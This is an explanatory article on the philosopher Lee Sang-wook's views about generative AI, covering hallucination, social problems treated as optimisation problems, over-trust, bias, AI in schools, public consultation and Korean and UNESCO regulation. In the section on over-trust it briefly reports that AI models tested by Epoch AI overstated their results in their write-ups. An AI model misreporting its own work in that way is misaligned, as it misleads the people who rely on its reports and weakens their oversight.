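# Lee Sang-wook's public commentary on generative AI and ChatGPT in Korean media

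## Who Lee Sang-wook is and where Lee has spoken about AI

Lee Sang-wook (이상욱; Sang Wook Yi in some English-language sources) is a South Korean philosopher of science and technology at Hanyang University in Seoul. Lee sits on a UNESCO commission that advises on the ethics of science, and helped draft UNESCO's global recommendation on the ethics of AI. Lee has also written about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Lee is interested mainly in what users need to know about the technology's failings, what schools should teach, and how governments should regulate it, and less in the engineering.

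### Posts and career

Lee Sang-wook holds a tenured post in philosophy at Hanyang University, with a joint appointment in artificial intelligence. Lee works on the philosophy of science (how researchers arrive at their claims and how reliable those claims are), the philosophy of technology, and science, technology and society (how research and social life shape each other). In late 2020 Lee was directing the university's centre for the ethics, law and policy of science and technology, and from 2021 to 2023 was president of the Korean Society for Philosophy of Science.

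Lee has been a member of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST) since 2018. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, set up this advisory body in 1998. UNESCO's director-general appoints its members as individuals, not as government representatives, and their advice is not binding on states. Lee then joined a second UNESCO body, the Ad Hoc Expert Group, whose 24 specialists drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence that member states adopted in November 2021. Because Lee helped draft the Recommendation, Lee's later praise of it for anticipating the international debate is not an independent assessment.

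Lee's connection with the Korea Institute of Science & Technology Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP) is less clear. KISTEP runs Korea's official technology assessments, which study a technology's likely social effects to inform public decisions. A biographical note in the Rathenau Instituut's *Greatest benefit of AI is the human-machine collaboration* (2020) calls Lee "a former chairperson and committee member" of KISTEP. The pairing of the two titles suggests that Lee most likely sat on a committee convened by KISTEP and chaired it for a time, though the wording could also mean that Lee once headed the institute. The note names no committee and gives no dates.

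In a later policy brief on how Korea is carrying out the UNESCO Recommendation, *유네스코 「인공지능 윤리 권고」 이행을 위한 한국의 ‘준비도 평가’ …*, Lee (2024) describes KISTEP's work without mentioning any post there. The brief lists Lee only as a professor of philosophy at Hanyang. The evidence therefore does not establish that Lee is a former head of KISTEP.

According to the brief, KISTEP has carried out its assessments since 2003 under the Framework Act on Science and Technology, and does so every year. Each one covers economic, social, legal and environmental effects, and effects that differ by gender. The subject for 2024 was trustworthy and safe AI, and Lee expected KISTEP to combine expert analysis with discussion among ordinary citizens.

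### How ChatGPT answers, and why philosophers entered the news

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to give useful answers. Lim Heui-seok (2026), in *AI should be Handmaid of Human and Business*, illustrates the prediction step with an unfinished Korean sentence, "I, yesterday, rice". Korean puts the verb last, so the next word might be "ate" or "bought". The model gives a probability to every candidate token, which can be a whole word or a piece of one. It picks a token, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. To produce a long essay, the model starts from the user's question and repeats these steps hundreds or thousands of times. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated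 given the question and all the tokens before it.

Those probabilities come from training. The model predicts the next token in a real text, and developers adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 (2018) to 1.5 billion in GPT-2 (2019) and 175 billion in GPT-3 (2020), according to Kim Myung-joo's *보다 안전한 AI 생태계와 디지털 시민의식* (2025). In a second stage of training, people judge the model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answers people prefer.

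The basic loop doesn't check statements against the world, so a model can produce a fluent but false answer, which researchers call hallucination. Kim Seong-beom (2025), a professor at Korea University, compares the model to a boastful academic who, when asked about an unfamiliar subject, pieces together something plausible instead of admitting ignorance, though Kim adds that the model has no intention to deceive. Newer systems can also use outside tools, but the underlying model still writes by prediction. Lim describes AI agents that produce programs or reports on their own from a single instruction.

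Specialists knew most of this well before ChatGPT. GPT-3 had existed for more than two years, but the sociologist Kim Hong-yeol (2023) recalls in *챗GPT, 뉴사피엔스의 탄생* that most people took no interest because they had no way to use it. Koreans got their most dramatic sight of AI in the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and Google's program AlphaGo, but only as spectators. ChatGPT let people try the technology for themselves, and it passed 100 million monthly users within two months. The AI researcher Byoung-Tak Zhang similarly said in an interview with Seoul National University that the public had accepted AlphaGo as a matter for experts, whereas anyone can use language.

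Philosophers also study language. Choi So-young (2024), in *챗GPT 시대 인공지능기술의 의미 연구*, argues that ChatGPT began a new stage for AI because it works with language, on which human thought and communication rest, whereas earlier systems had succeeded at chess, Go or making images. The philosopher David Chalmers said in WashU's *Q&A* that the GPT models were new because they were suddenly good at many things, while AI systems had for some years been very good at particular ones.

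Ethics was also part of the coverage early on. Kim Myung-joo cites a Financial Times magazine interview in which executives of Alphabet, Google's parent company, explained why a rival had released its system first. They said Google had built a more powerful system but held it back until it could control the social and ethical risks. This explanation was flattering to Google, but it made the ethics of release part of the business news.

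Korean institutions turned to philosophers for comment. At the Global HR Forum in Seoul on 2 November 2023, Kim Jae-in (2023), in *철학자가 바라본 인공지능*, said that today's technology has an accelerator but neither brakes nor a steering wheel, and that philosophy has to supply them. In Seoul National University's *AI Is a Mirror of Humans*, the philosophy professor Eunsoo Lee and Bonkwon Koo, the director of the Human & Digital Lab, discussed how people and AI might coexist. Lee Sang-wook's background was unusual even among these philosophers, because Lee had worked on an international text about AI ethics before most Koreans had used a chatbot.

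### The record of Lee's statements

The only records of Lee's views on AI that can be read in full are a 2020 interview and the 2024 policy brief, which grew out of a talk. Neither appeared in a Korean newspaper or on Korean television. Lee may well have spoken there too, but the name is common in Korea, so a press quotation from a "Professor Lee Sang-wook" can't be reliably attributed to this Lee unless it also mentions Hanyang or philosophy.

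The interview dates from 15 December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT's release. The Rathenau Instituut, the Dutch counterpart of KISTEP in technology assessment, was following the drafting of the UNESCO Recommendation as a national observer. It published the interview in #theWorld&AI, a blog series in which it asked thinkers from around the world what the international discussion ought to cover. Lee warned against handing social conflicts to AI as if they were optimisation problems, solved by maximising or minimising one quantity, and argued that the greatest benefits come from people and machines working together.

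The Rathenau Instituut published its questions and Lee's answers at length in English, so readers can follow Lee's reasoning as well as the conclusions, which a one-line press quotation seldom allows. However, the institute wrote the introduction, including the description of the engineers' and officials' habit of mind as Lee's "biggest concern". The interview is good evidence of what Lee thought before ChatGPT, but Lee was discussing systems that optimise data and automate decisions and did not mention chatbots.

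The next dated item is a talk Lee gave on 18 June 2024 at the Korean National Commission for UNESCO, a few weeks after Seoul co-hosted an international AI summit. Lee presented a draft on Korea's progress in carrying out the Recommendation. The respondents were Kim Myung-joo, then introduced as a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, and Moon A-ram of the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state research body. Lee thanks both for comments that substantially improved the section on international governance.

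The commission published the finished brief on 9 August 2024. Its main claim is that Korea already follows the Recommendation fairly well by its own methods and should now help companies, officials and users get better at handling AI ethically. To support this, Lee holds that ChatGPT's hallucinations and toxic output showed the world why ordinary users need AI literacy, roughly the ability to use AI while understanding its limits and judging what it produces. Lee also considers ChatGPT's release a turning point in international regulation.

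The brief is stronger evidence of Lee's views on generative AI than the other document, because Lee signed it and the commission states that an author's opinions may differ from its official position. But much of the text describes two UNESCO questionnaires, one measuring how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation and the other examining the ethical effects of a particular AI system. Lee's own judgments are easiest to identify where Lee writes in the first person, as when Lee "personally" expects the leading AI companies to keep taking part in international talks about regulation.

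The brief covers the technology itself in less detail. It mentions hallucination and toxicity without giving examples or indicating how often they occur. This is natural enough in a paper for policymakers, but much of the detail has to come from other evidence. Although Lee helped draft the Recommendation, the brief does not advocate everything UNESCO proposes. Lee sees no pressing reason for Korea to undergo the agency's readiness assessment, and suggests that countries with their own AI strategies may find it a nuisance.

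Lee wrote all this while the National Assembly was still working on the AI Basic Act, South Korea's framework law on artificial intelligence, so the brief's advice on the act is about a bill.

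## What Lee says AI can and cannot do

Lee's only dated comment on ChatGPT's limits is the short remark about hallucination and toxic output in the 2024 policy brief. Most of Lee's reasoning about what AI can and cannot do comes from the December 2020 interview, before ChatGPT existed. Lee argued then that engineering alone cannot solve social problems, that people would come to trust AI too widely, and that those debating biased systems overlooked what AI could teach people about themselves.

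### False answers and machine understanding

Hallucination raises the question of whether a system that writes fluently understands anything. Lee's advice about literacy applies either way, because readers who cannot tell a true statement from a fluent false one need the same skills.

Other Korean philosophers have also addressed the question. Kim Hyunseop of Seoul National University, in an abstract for the ELSI Center's *2023년 제2회 인공지능 ELSI 심포지움* (2023), describes models such as ChatGPT as "basically sequence predictors". Shin Sangkyu of Ewha Womans University is warier of judging machines by how they work. In *인공지능의 위협과 도전* (2024), Shin considers the novelist Ted Chiang's argument that ChatGPT can produce a greeting but is not glad to see anyone, so it has no intention to communicate and is not really using language. Shin asks whether defining intelligence by the features of human intelligence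 is a human-centred prejudice. Aeroplanes, for comparison, fly without being artificial birds. Shin also describes the "AI effect", in which people call a task intelligent until a machine does it and they learn how the machine works.

Given Shin's point, we can't conclude that ChatGPT is not intelligent just because it predicts the next word. Nor does the point show that ChatGPT understands anything. Shin cites the philosopher Jack Copeland's view that people will have to decide whether AI can think, since no fact will settle it. Users can still find out where a model fails. In *언어와 인공지능 그리고 의식*, Choi Seung-rak, a logician at Hallym University, describes having students criticise texts that GPT has written and argue with it until it contradicts itself. An exercise like this measures reliability but leaves the nature of understanding open, roughly as Lee's comment does.

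### Social problems as optimisation problems

Lee's 2020 argument begins with how an optimising system works. Engineers choose a quantity *f* to minimise, and the system searches the available policies *x* for the one with the lowest *f*(*x*). Better data and faster computers improve the search, but it cannot start until somebody has chosen *f*. For a delivery company, *f* might be fuel or time, and few people will object to either. When the problem concerns human behaviour, people disagree about what should count, and each choice favours some people over others. Choosing *f* is then partly a political and social decision, so the problem is no longer one for engineers alone.

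Lee's example was a research project on teenage delinquency that the Korean government had recently started. The researchers collected data on how teenagers ate, slept and exercised and where they spent their time, then put it into an AI system and asked what could lower delinquency. One option was to minimise the hours teenagers were awake after midnight. The researchers had assumed that teenagers who stay up late are more likely to break the law and develop bad habits. Lee called this a possible hypothesis that good social research needed to verify, and said the engineers had simply optimised a common-sense notion. Nobody applied the results. Lee did not name the project or the researchers in the interview with the Rathenau Instituut, so the story rests on Lee's account alone.

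An invented case shows how such a project can go wrong even with accurate data. Suppose a town has 1,000 teenagers, and 200 of them have no adult at home in the evening. Teenagers without an adult at home are more likely to stay up late and to offend. In this group, 30% offend, compared with 5% of the other 800. Within each group, bedtime makes no difference to offending.

| Invented figures | Awake after midnight | Asleep by midnight |
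|---|---|---|
| No adult at home (200) | 160 teenagers, 48 offend | 40 teenagers, 12 offend |
| Adult at home (800) | 160 teenagers, 8 offend | 640 teenagers, 32 offend |
| All (1,000) | 320 teenagers, 56 offend (17.5%) | 680 teenagers, 44 offend (6.5%) |

In the bottom row, late sleepers offend at nearly three times the rate of the others, but getting them to bed earlier would not reduce offending. If the town got every teenager to bed by midnight, the system would fully meet its target, cutting the number awake after midnight from 320 to zero. But 30% of the 200 and 5% of the 800 would still offend, which again makes 100 offenders, not the roughly 65 there would be if early nights brought everyone's rate down to 6.5%. On these figures, putting an adult in the 200 homes would cut the total to 50, but the goal of minimising late nights does not steer a system towards that policy.

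This mistake is factual, and better research would correct it. A team that included a sociologist and ran a proper trial could discover that bedtimes don't matter. Lee's example therefore supports the need for social research more directly than it supports the claim about politics. Political questions would remain even if the engineers were right that early nights reduce offending. Officials would still have to decide whether the reduction justified controlling when teenagers sleep, and whether a student revising at one in the morning should count the same as one out drinking. The hypothesis also grouped lawbreaking with bad habits, and data cannot establish how many bad habits are as serious as one crime.

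Governments chose crude targets long before they had AI, and Lee's argument also applies to a ministry using a spreadsheet. Lee thought the habit of turning everything into an optimisation problem might be slightly characteristic of South Korea. Lee also reported that none of the other 23 experts in the UNESCO drafting group treated broadening engineers' outlook as a real priority. They recognised the tension but seemed to have no example from their own countries.

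Hyundeuk Cheon, a philosopher of science at Seoul National University, discussed such an example from the United States at a workshop in Seoul in November 2025, whose proceedings Soyoung Choi summarises in *Shaping AI*. According to the Goethe-Institut's *The AI Decision-making Dilemma*, a public school in Washington, DC, dismissed the teacher Sarah Wysocki after an evaluation system gave her a low score, even though people recognised her as an excellent teacher. The school board's only explanation was that the algorithm had computed the score. Here too, officials had used a measurable quantity in place of something people would have wanted to argue about.

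### Who has the authority to set a goal

Lee discussed systems that needed a human to choose the variable. A language model in 2026 can help with that choice. An official can ask one for ten ways to measure delinquency, with the objections to each, and its output may well include a warning that late nights and offending could share a cause. This looks like a serious problem for Lee's argument, because a machine now seems able to take the step that Lee reserved for people.

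The argument still holds if we distinguish proposing a goal from having the authority to set it. A model might suggest counting arrests, victims' reports or days missed from school. Arrest figures depend on where the police patrol, while victims' reports leave out people who are afraid to come forward. Someone has to choose between these measures on behalf of the people affected, who need to be able to question the choice and get it changed. Producing a good list doesn't give a model the authority to make that choice, just as writing a good report doesn't make a consultant a minister. Cheon similarly holds that humans must decide which goals to prioritise, which errors are dangerous and which data to leave out. Cheon adds that officials owe the public reasons it can accept, which Wysocki never received.

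A model's proposals also depend on earlier human choices. Kim Jae-in, the philosopher who spoke at the 2023 Global HR Forum, made this point using a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. An artificial agent has no basis for choosing its next move without feedback on what is good or bad, and it can recognise some of its input as a reward only if it has a built-in standard for doing so. Animals seem to have such a standard built in, since they treat pain and hunger as bad. Language models get much of theirs from developers and the people who judge their answers in training. When an official asks a model what a city should aim for, the answer will partly reflect those people's preferences, and the official may not know who they were.

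This suggests that authority may pass to the companies that build the systems, a risk Lee did not discuss in 2020. Shin warns against letting a few powerful people in large technology firms decide how society adopts AI, and Cheon also opposes letting multinational corporations define the future.

The distinction between proposing and deciding is also useful only while people can still refuse a proposal. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it has very little authority in practice, despite having it formally. Kim Mi-jeong (2026), in *AI 시대 인간 주도권 지키려면*, reports that experts disagree about how to keep people in control. Some would stop the development of superintelligence that humans would struggle to control. Others would use AI but leave judgement and responsibility to people. Lee's 2020 argument is closer to the second position. Lee gives a good reason why people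 should set the goals, but says much less about how they could keep doing so if AI systems became far more capable.

### Over-trust

In 2020, Lee accepted that AI can be a great help in some areas, such as self-driving cars, which respond to traffic faster and, in Lee's view, more objectively than people do. But success in one area does not automatically carry over to another. Lee expected that as AI got better at solving complex problems, people would come to believe it could solve every difficult problem, including social conflicts. Lee found that prospect frightening and hoped the worry would prove unfounded.

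This argument combines a claim about machines with a prediction about people. The claim about machines was easier to defend in 2020, when a program that played Go could do nothing else. Today a single language model can write software, translate a contract and work on a theorem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Failure in one area does not automatically carry over to others either, and anyone who had concluded from chatbots' false answers that language models could never do serious mathematics was wrong.

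Other results from the same autumn support Lee. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a method for training AI that would match a recent human one they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method and still did not fully solve the task. Machine learning research is also much closer to mathematics and programming than the study of teenage delinquency is. The models overstated their results in their write-ups, so a manager who read only those would have trusted the work too much.

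Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a way to reconcile these findings in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Alpöge's proof is an extreme case of a verifiable answer. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Accepting the theorem is not over-trust, because it relies on these checks rather than on Claude's judgement.

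Lee's claim about machines therefore needs some revision. Success in one subject now carries over to many others, but less reliably where results are hard to check. Social conflicts are especially hard because, as in the optimisation argument, the parties disagree about what would count as a solution and so cannot agree on a test for one. Faster progress in mathematics would not remove this difficulty, although models may well improve at the parts of social research that people can check, such as finding the shared cause in the invented town. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

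Lee's prediction about people is harder to assess, because testing models cannot show what the public believes about them. Lee cited no survey or experiment to support it. The delinquency project is weak evidence, because the researchers' mistake was to trust their own common-sense notion, and no one put the result into practice. Cheon does say that a related assumption is common, namely that people may be biased while technology can be more objective. Cheon calls it misleading and dangerous to think technology is automatically more objective. That criticism also applies to Lee's remark about self-driving cars, because although a car may react faster than any driver, people still decided which errors its designers should work hardest to avoid.

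### Human and machine bias

In 2020, Lee said that international discussions should not concentrate too much on the biases of AI systems. Lee did not deny that the systems are biased, but argued that AI can help people learn about their own biases. Lee cited research in psychology and neuroscience that has found people to be heavily biased without intending it, and said that they absorb these biases from the society that educates them.

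To illustrate unintended bias, Lee told a story about the writer Malcolm Gladwell, whom Lee described as an ardent supporter of laws against racism. Lee said that in an experiment recording responses to black and white people, Gladwell's skin response was stronger to black people. Gladwell tells a similar story in the book *Blink* (2005), but about taking the Implicit Association Test, in which a computer times how quickly a person sorts faces and words into categories. The result was a moderate automatic preference for white people, which disturbed Gladwell, whose mother is Jamaican. Lee may have been recalling this test and misremembered the method. Either version illustrates unintended bias, though psychologists dispute how well scores on the test predict what people do. Neither version involves AI, so the story doesn't show that AI can reveal bias.

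A more recent Korean example comes from Han Se-eok, who directs an institute for AI in government at Dong-A University and has used AI to analyse 32 types of unfairness. In *AI isn't all-powerful, but it can expose the unfairness in our society* (The Herald Business, 2026), Han argues that AI cannot judge what is fair but can reveal structural inequalities that Korean society has long ignored. This is very close to what Lee had in mind.

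Shin uses the same image as a warning. Drawing on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's book *The AI Mirror* (2024), Shin describes systems that reflect the errors and prejudices in their data and so reproduce the past. They can entrench stereotypes about race, gender and class. If a company uses such a system to make decisions, revealing a prejudice does not help the people it rejects.

Scale makes this worse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 loan officers each handle 1,000 applications from one ethnic group, and ten of the officers wrongly refuse an extra 5% of theirs. That is 500 wrongful refusals, and an applicant who meets a prejudiced officer can try another. If the bank replaces all 100 officers with one system that has learned the habits of those ten, there are 5,000 wrongful refusals, and applicants get the same answer at every branch. Even if human bias is widespread, that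 is no reason to worry less about a system that repeats it on this scale.

Scale also makes the bias easier to measure, which helps Lee's case. Researchers can run the bank's system on thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnic group, and count how often the answers differ. They could hardly do that with a loan officer, who would get tired or notice the pattern. But they need access to the system, and Cheon points out that companies sometimes deliberately keep their systems opaque to protect trade secrets. Pressure to open them up comes largely from the debate about biased AI, which Lee thought got too much attention. Lee's argument is a good one for using AI to study prejudice, but it gives no reason to worry less about using the same system to decide who gets a loan.

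## What Lee says about education, society and governance

### Working with AI

Lee closed the December 2020 interview with the Rathenau Instituut by asking for more discussion of how people and AI can work together. In Lee's view, AI's greatest benefits can come only from successful human-machine collaboration. Lee did not define the term or give an example, but it usually means dividing a task so that people and AI together do better than either would alone. This differs from replacement, where AI does the whole job, and from mere tool use, where the person does better with AI than without it but the AI might have done better still alone.

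Suppose a contract contains 100 errors. A lawyer working alone finds 70 of them and an AI system finds 90. If the two miss errors independently, the lawyer catches seven of the ten errors the system misses, and their collaboration finds 97. If the lawyer misses the same ten errors as the system, they find only 90 together. If the lawyer finds nothing new and wrongly strikes out one in ten of the system's correct findings, the total falls to 81. The lawyer may still be pleased with the tool, since 81 is more than 70, but the client would have done better with the AI alone.

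Collaboration therefore helps when people and machines make different mistakes and the person can tell which of them is right. Trusting the system too much removes this benefit, because a lawyer who accepts its list without reading it adds nothing.

The benefit also shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI finds 99 of the 100 errors, the lawyer's independent check raises the expected total only to 99.7. This is a problem for Lee's claim that the greatest benefits can come *only* from collaboration. The claim is easier to defend for social problems, where someone with the authority to choose the goal has to do so.

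Lee has commented on work only once since ChatGPT's release. In the 2024 policy brief, Lee expects many of the skills needed for future jobs to presuppose the use of AI. Yoo Hwa-seon, Yoon Byeong-seong and Choi Hee-seok (2024), in *인공지능 윤리(AI Ethics)*, similarly advise people to see AI as a helper that improves their abilities, not a complete replacement for them. But employers can ignore such advice. At the 2025 workshop in Seoul that Soyoung Choi summarises, Yeo-kyung Chang of the Digital Justice Network cited Korean call-centre agents whose employers had laid them off and replaced them with AI.

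Jeon Chang-bae, who heads the International AI Ethics Association, a Korean non-profit, is much more pessimistic than Lee. In an interview with Park Sang-hyeok of the news site Pressian, *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해* (December 2026), Jeon predicted that everyone, including manual workers, would eventually lose their job. Jeon's only stated reason is the speed of technical progress, which doesn't determine how quickly employers will act on it. The two forecasts may also describe different periods. Skill with AI is valuable as long as a person and a system together outperform the system alone, but it would not protect a lawyer whose checking catches less than one extra error per contract.

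### AI in schools

Lee's advice on education comes mainly at the end of the 2024 brief. It concerns education in general and does not specifically address universities or essay-writing. Lee agrees that skilful use of AI will matter a great deal to future citizens, but holds that using AI in education is worthwhile only if students also learn exactly what its limits are and how to examine its output critically. Korean educators take readily to new technology and were concentrating on its advantages, so Lee called for a roadmap towards a broader kind of AI literacy.

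Lee wants policymakers and officials to have this training too. The UNESCO Recommendation proposed it in 2021, and Lee admits that critics could have called the idea rather grandiose then. Most people working on AI ethics at the time thought the main task was to build unbiased, trustworthy systems, and they gave less thought to users.

The evidence on whether AI helps students learn is thin. Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026) that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies, about 3%, that could test cause and effect. Comparing students who use AI with those who don't can mislead, because students choose whether to use it. If struggling students use it more, for example, AI may appear to cause their low marks. The review also found that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice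 than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

This supports Lee's general point that how students use AI matters, but it does not show whether teaching them about AI's failings makes their use more beneficial. To test Lee's condition directly, researchers could give two groups of classes the same AI tutor, teach only one group how the tutor goes wrong, and compare how much each group learned and how many planted errors each caught.

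Choi Seung-rak, the Hallym University logician whose students argue with GPT, explains why doing the work matters. His *생성형 AI 시대, AI를 어떻게 활용할 것인가* reports that more than 80% of university students were using generative AI in their studies within two years of ChatGPT's release. Choi is concerned about cognitive offloading, or handing one's thinking to a device. AI is excellent for producing more work faster, but it cannot deepen learners' thinking for them. Choi draws on the psychologist Robert Bjork's idea of desirable difficulties, the finding that some kinds of effort slow students down during practice but help them remember later. A tool that removes this effort can therefore improve students' homework while weakening their learning.

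Schools and employers therefore want different things from collaboration with AI. The lawyer's client cares how many errors the lawyer and the AI find together, while a teacher cares how many the student could find alone next year, which even a perfect joint score doesn't measure. Lee asks schools to teach both skilled use of AI and critical judgement of its output. These goals can conflict, because a student who had AI write the history essay may not know enough history to notice a false date. Choi Seung-rak addresses this conflict in detail that Lee's brief lacks, dividing learning into six activities, including acquiring basic knowledge, generating ideas and final assessment, and setting separate standards for when to use AI in each.

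Students disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable. Gaya Nadarajan of Sungkyunkwan University compared students at Korean and Canadian colleges. Soyoung Choi reports that the Canadians were more likely to consider using AI cheating, while the Koreans tended to see learning as collaborative and AI as a study aid. Both groups increasingly thought it unethical to have AI write code. Nadarajan wants clear guidelines that help students decide for themselves when accepting help becomes avoiding responsibility, and now questions students after lectures instead of relying on the usual exercises and homework.

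By late 2026, a scandal over cheating with AI around the university entrance exam had made this a national argument in Korea. Jeon told Park that there had been warnings about devices such as smart glasses in earlier exams, and that the education authorities had met in July but produced countermeasures only a week before the exam. The AI literacy Lee recommends would not have prevented the cheating, because a student who cheats with smart glasses may understand the system's limits well.

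### Why Lee wants the public involved

In 2020 Lee traced Korea's interest in public participation to its years of authoritarian rule. Officials in those years assumed that people object to a technology only because they lack information, so experts need only explain it. Scholars call this the information deficit model. Lee summed up the officials' attitude as "Trust us, we are the experts". The uprisings and demonstrations of the 1980s and 1990s removed the authoritarian government, and Lee said Korea had since developed a very strong tradition of public engagement.

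Lee told the Rathenau Instituut that Korean governments had learned from experience that leaving the public out can backfire, even if they do not always enjoy consulting it. Lee's main example was the 2008 protests over American beef, which Lee acknowledged had nothing to do with the impact of technology. Korea had halted imports in 2003 after mad-cow disease was found in American cattle. When the government moved to allow them again, up to a million people gathered in a series of peaceful candlelit demonstrations in central Seoul. The imports eventually resumed, but with restrictions.

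Lee also mentioned critics who accused the government of trying to please Washington. A leaflet on cattle disease wouldn't address that accusation, which concerns whose interests the government was serving. A defender of the deficit model could still argue that the protesters overestimated the danger from the beef and that clearer information would have calmed them. The protests are good evidence that excluding people can be harmful, but weaker evidence that consultation improves decisions, since the demonstrators took to the streets after the government had already decided.

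Lee hoped to involve people earlier through technology assessment. The Korean government began these assessments in 2003, prompted by a nanotechnology initiative the year before. The public has had a growing part in them since 2015, after discussions among experts, officials and KISTEP. For the 2024 assessment of trustworthy and safe AI, KISTEP chose applications whose effects ordinary people can easily picture: AI for the brain, medical AI and humanoid robots. Another state body, the National Information Society Agency, questioned only companies and experts when it assessed AI services in health and finance in 2023. According to Lee, it planned to include ordinary citizens in 2024, when it turned to education and transport. Lee doesn't describe a case in which citizens' views changed a policy on AI, which would be the best evidence for this approach.

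One objection to consultation is that it is too slow for AI. KISTEP completes one assessment a year, while ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users two months after its release. Jeon also blames Korea's poor handling of AI's side effects partly on public awareness lagging behind the technology.

Lee does not answer this objection directly in either 2020 or 2024. Lee's account of UNESCO's ethical impact assessment contains a partial reply, since officials can apply the assessment to a system already in use as well as to one still being designed. Lee thinks the design stage is ideal, but a later assessment can still identify harm and lead to changes. The exam scandal also suggests that consultation is often not the cause of delay. According to Jeon, officials had warnings and months to act, and Jeon does not mention a public consultation that delayed them. Some of the questions also change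 more slowly than the technology. If citizens had decided in 2024 who should pay when medical AI harms a patient, they would not need to start again with every new model.

### Korea between the technology giants and its own exporters

Lee described Korea in 2020 as between the developed and under-developed countries in AI, strong in semiconductors and memory chips but not among the leaders in AI itself. Lee said Korea sympathised with African countries on data sovereignty, the question of who controls the data a country's people produce. Koreans also fiercely disputed whether companies such as Facebook and Google were justified in collecting users' data without returning some of the benefits.

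At the same time, Korean AI start-ups were expanding into South-east Asia, Europe and South America, helped by demand for Korean films, dramas and cartoons. International rules that restrained Google would also restrain these start-ups. Korea therefore resented how the American companies operated but wanted a share of their market. Lee had heard officials from Bangladesh, Singapore, the Philippines and Japan describe the same struggle at UNESCO's Asia-Pacific consultation. Lee told the Rathenau Instituut that everyone would nonetheless benefit from international rules against collecting or using data unethically.

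By 2024 Lee put more emphasis on companies' need to get used to regulation. Before ChatGPT, the European Union was preparing binding rules while the United States stressed innovation. Lee says the leading countries came to agree in 2023 that it was too dangerous to let companies regulate the largest generative systems themselves. Lee cites the American executive order of 2023 and the EU's AI Act of 2024 as signs that regulation was becoming a constant. But President Donald Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

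Lee also argues that large AI companies accept some regulation out of self-interest. Rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow help keep rivals from catching up. Even a company without this motive benefits from joining the talks early if it expects regulation, because it can steer the rules towards something it can accept. This explanation is in tension with Lee's advice that Korea follow the emerging international framework and be cautious about rules that exist only in Korea. If the largest companies shaped that framework to suit themselves, it may put Korean latecomers at a disadvantage.

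Lee could answer that Korean exporters will have to meet foreign rules anyway. A company that already follows European law to sell in Europe pays little extra if Korean law requires the same things, but pays more for every requirement unique to Korea. This argument is sound for exporters but weaker for a small company that sells only at home, which would take on the costs of international standards without gaining a foreign market.

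### The UNESCO Recommendation

The most international text Lee has worked on is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The agency's director-general set up the drafting group in March 2020. Because of the pandemic, its members worked online from late March to early May, and UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) is dated 15 May. Member states took another eighteen months to agree on a final text. With so many drafters, it is hard to trace any passage to Lee.

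Lee considers the Recommendation the most comprehensive text of its time, whereas earlier international documents were closer to declarations of principle. It covers every stage of an AI system from design to use, and everyone involved, referred to as "AI actors". Its values include diversity and the flourishing of ecosystems as well as familiar ones such as transparency. It also sets out policy actions for governments, but states carry these out through their own laws and face no penalty if they do not.

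During the drafting, many member states said they agreed with the text but lacked the money or administrative capacity to act on it, and some did not know how to turn its principles into policies. UNESCO responded with the readiness assessment, which identifies what a country is missing. When Lee wrote in 2024, Brazil, Chile, Morocco and Senegal had completed it and 51 more countries were in the process. The Netherlands was the only technologically advanced country among them. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and Korea had not taken part, and Lee thought such countries were unlikely to, partly because the results might contradict their own AI strategies.

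That is a realistic account of how governments behave, but a contradiction with the national strategy is also the most useful thing an outside assessor could find. Lee thinks Korea can do without the assessment because it is, by any standard, a comparatively exemplary follower of the Recommendation. As evidence, Lee lists Korea's own measures, such as ethical principles, self-assessment checklists and certification for trustworthy AI. These show that the government has been active, but not whether companies behave any differently as a result, which outsiders would be better placed to judge.

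The Recommendation also came a year before ChatGPT. In June 2023 UNESCO published a short supplement applying it to such systems, and has since criticised companies for releasing generative AI to the public as an experiment without a proper ethical review.

### The AI Basic Act and the case for tougher rules

In the 2024 brief, Lee wanted the bill that became the AI Basic Act to reflect UNESCO's ethical impact assessment and the World Bank's assessment of how ready governments are for digital services. Lee also wanted the government's own assessments of AI services to act as a "helper", showing companies their weaknesses and how to correct them instead of awarding scores. Lee's aim was to help Korean companies cope with stricter rules abroad. The National Assembly passed the act on 26 December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026.

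Chang thinks the law gives people too little protection. Soyoung Choi reports that Chang objected that the act regulates high-risk and high-impact AI without explicitly prohibiting technologies such as emotion recognition and biometric surveillance, and that it exempts AI for defence and national security altogether. Victims also struggle to sue, because liability is split between the model's developer, the business that deploys it and the final user. Chang wants the law to require a human rights assessment of every system before its release, and to give people a way to complain and demand explanations.

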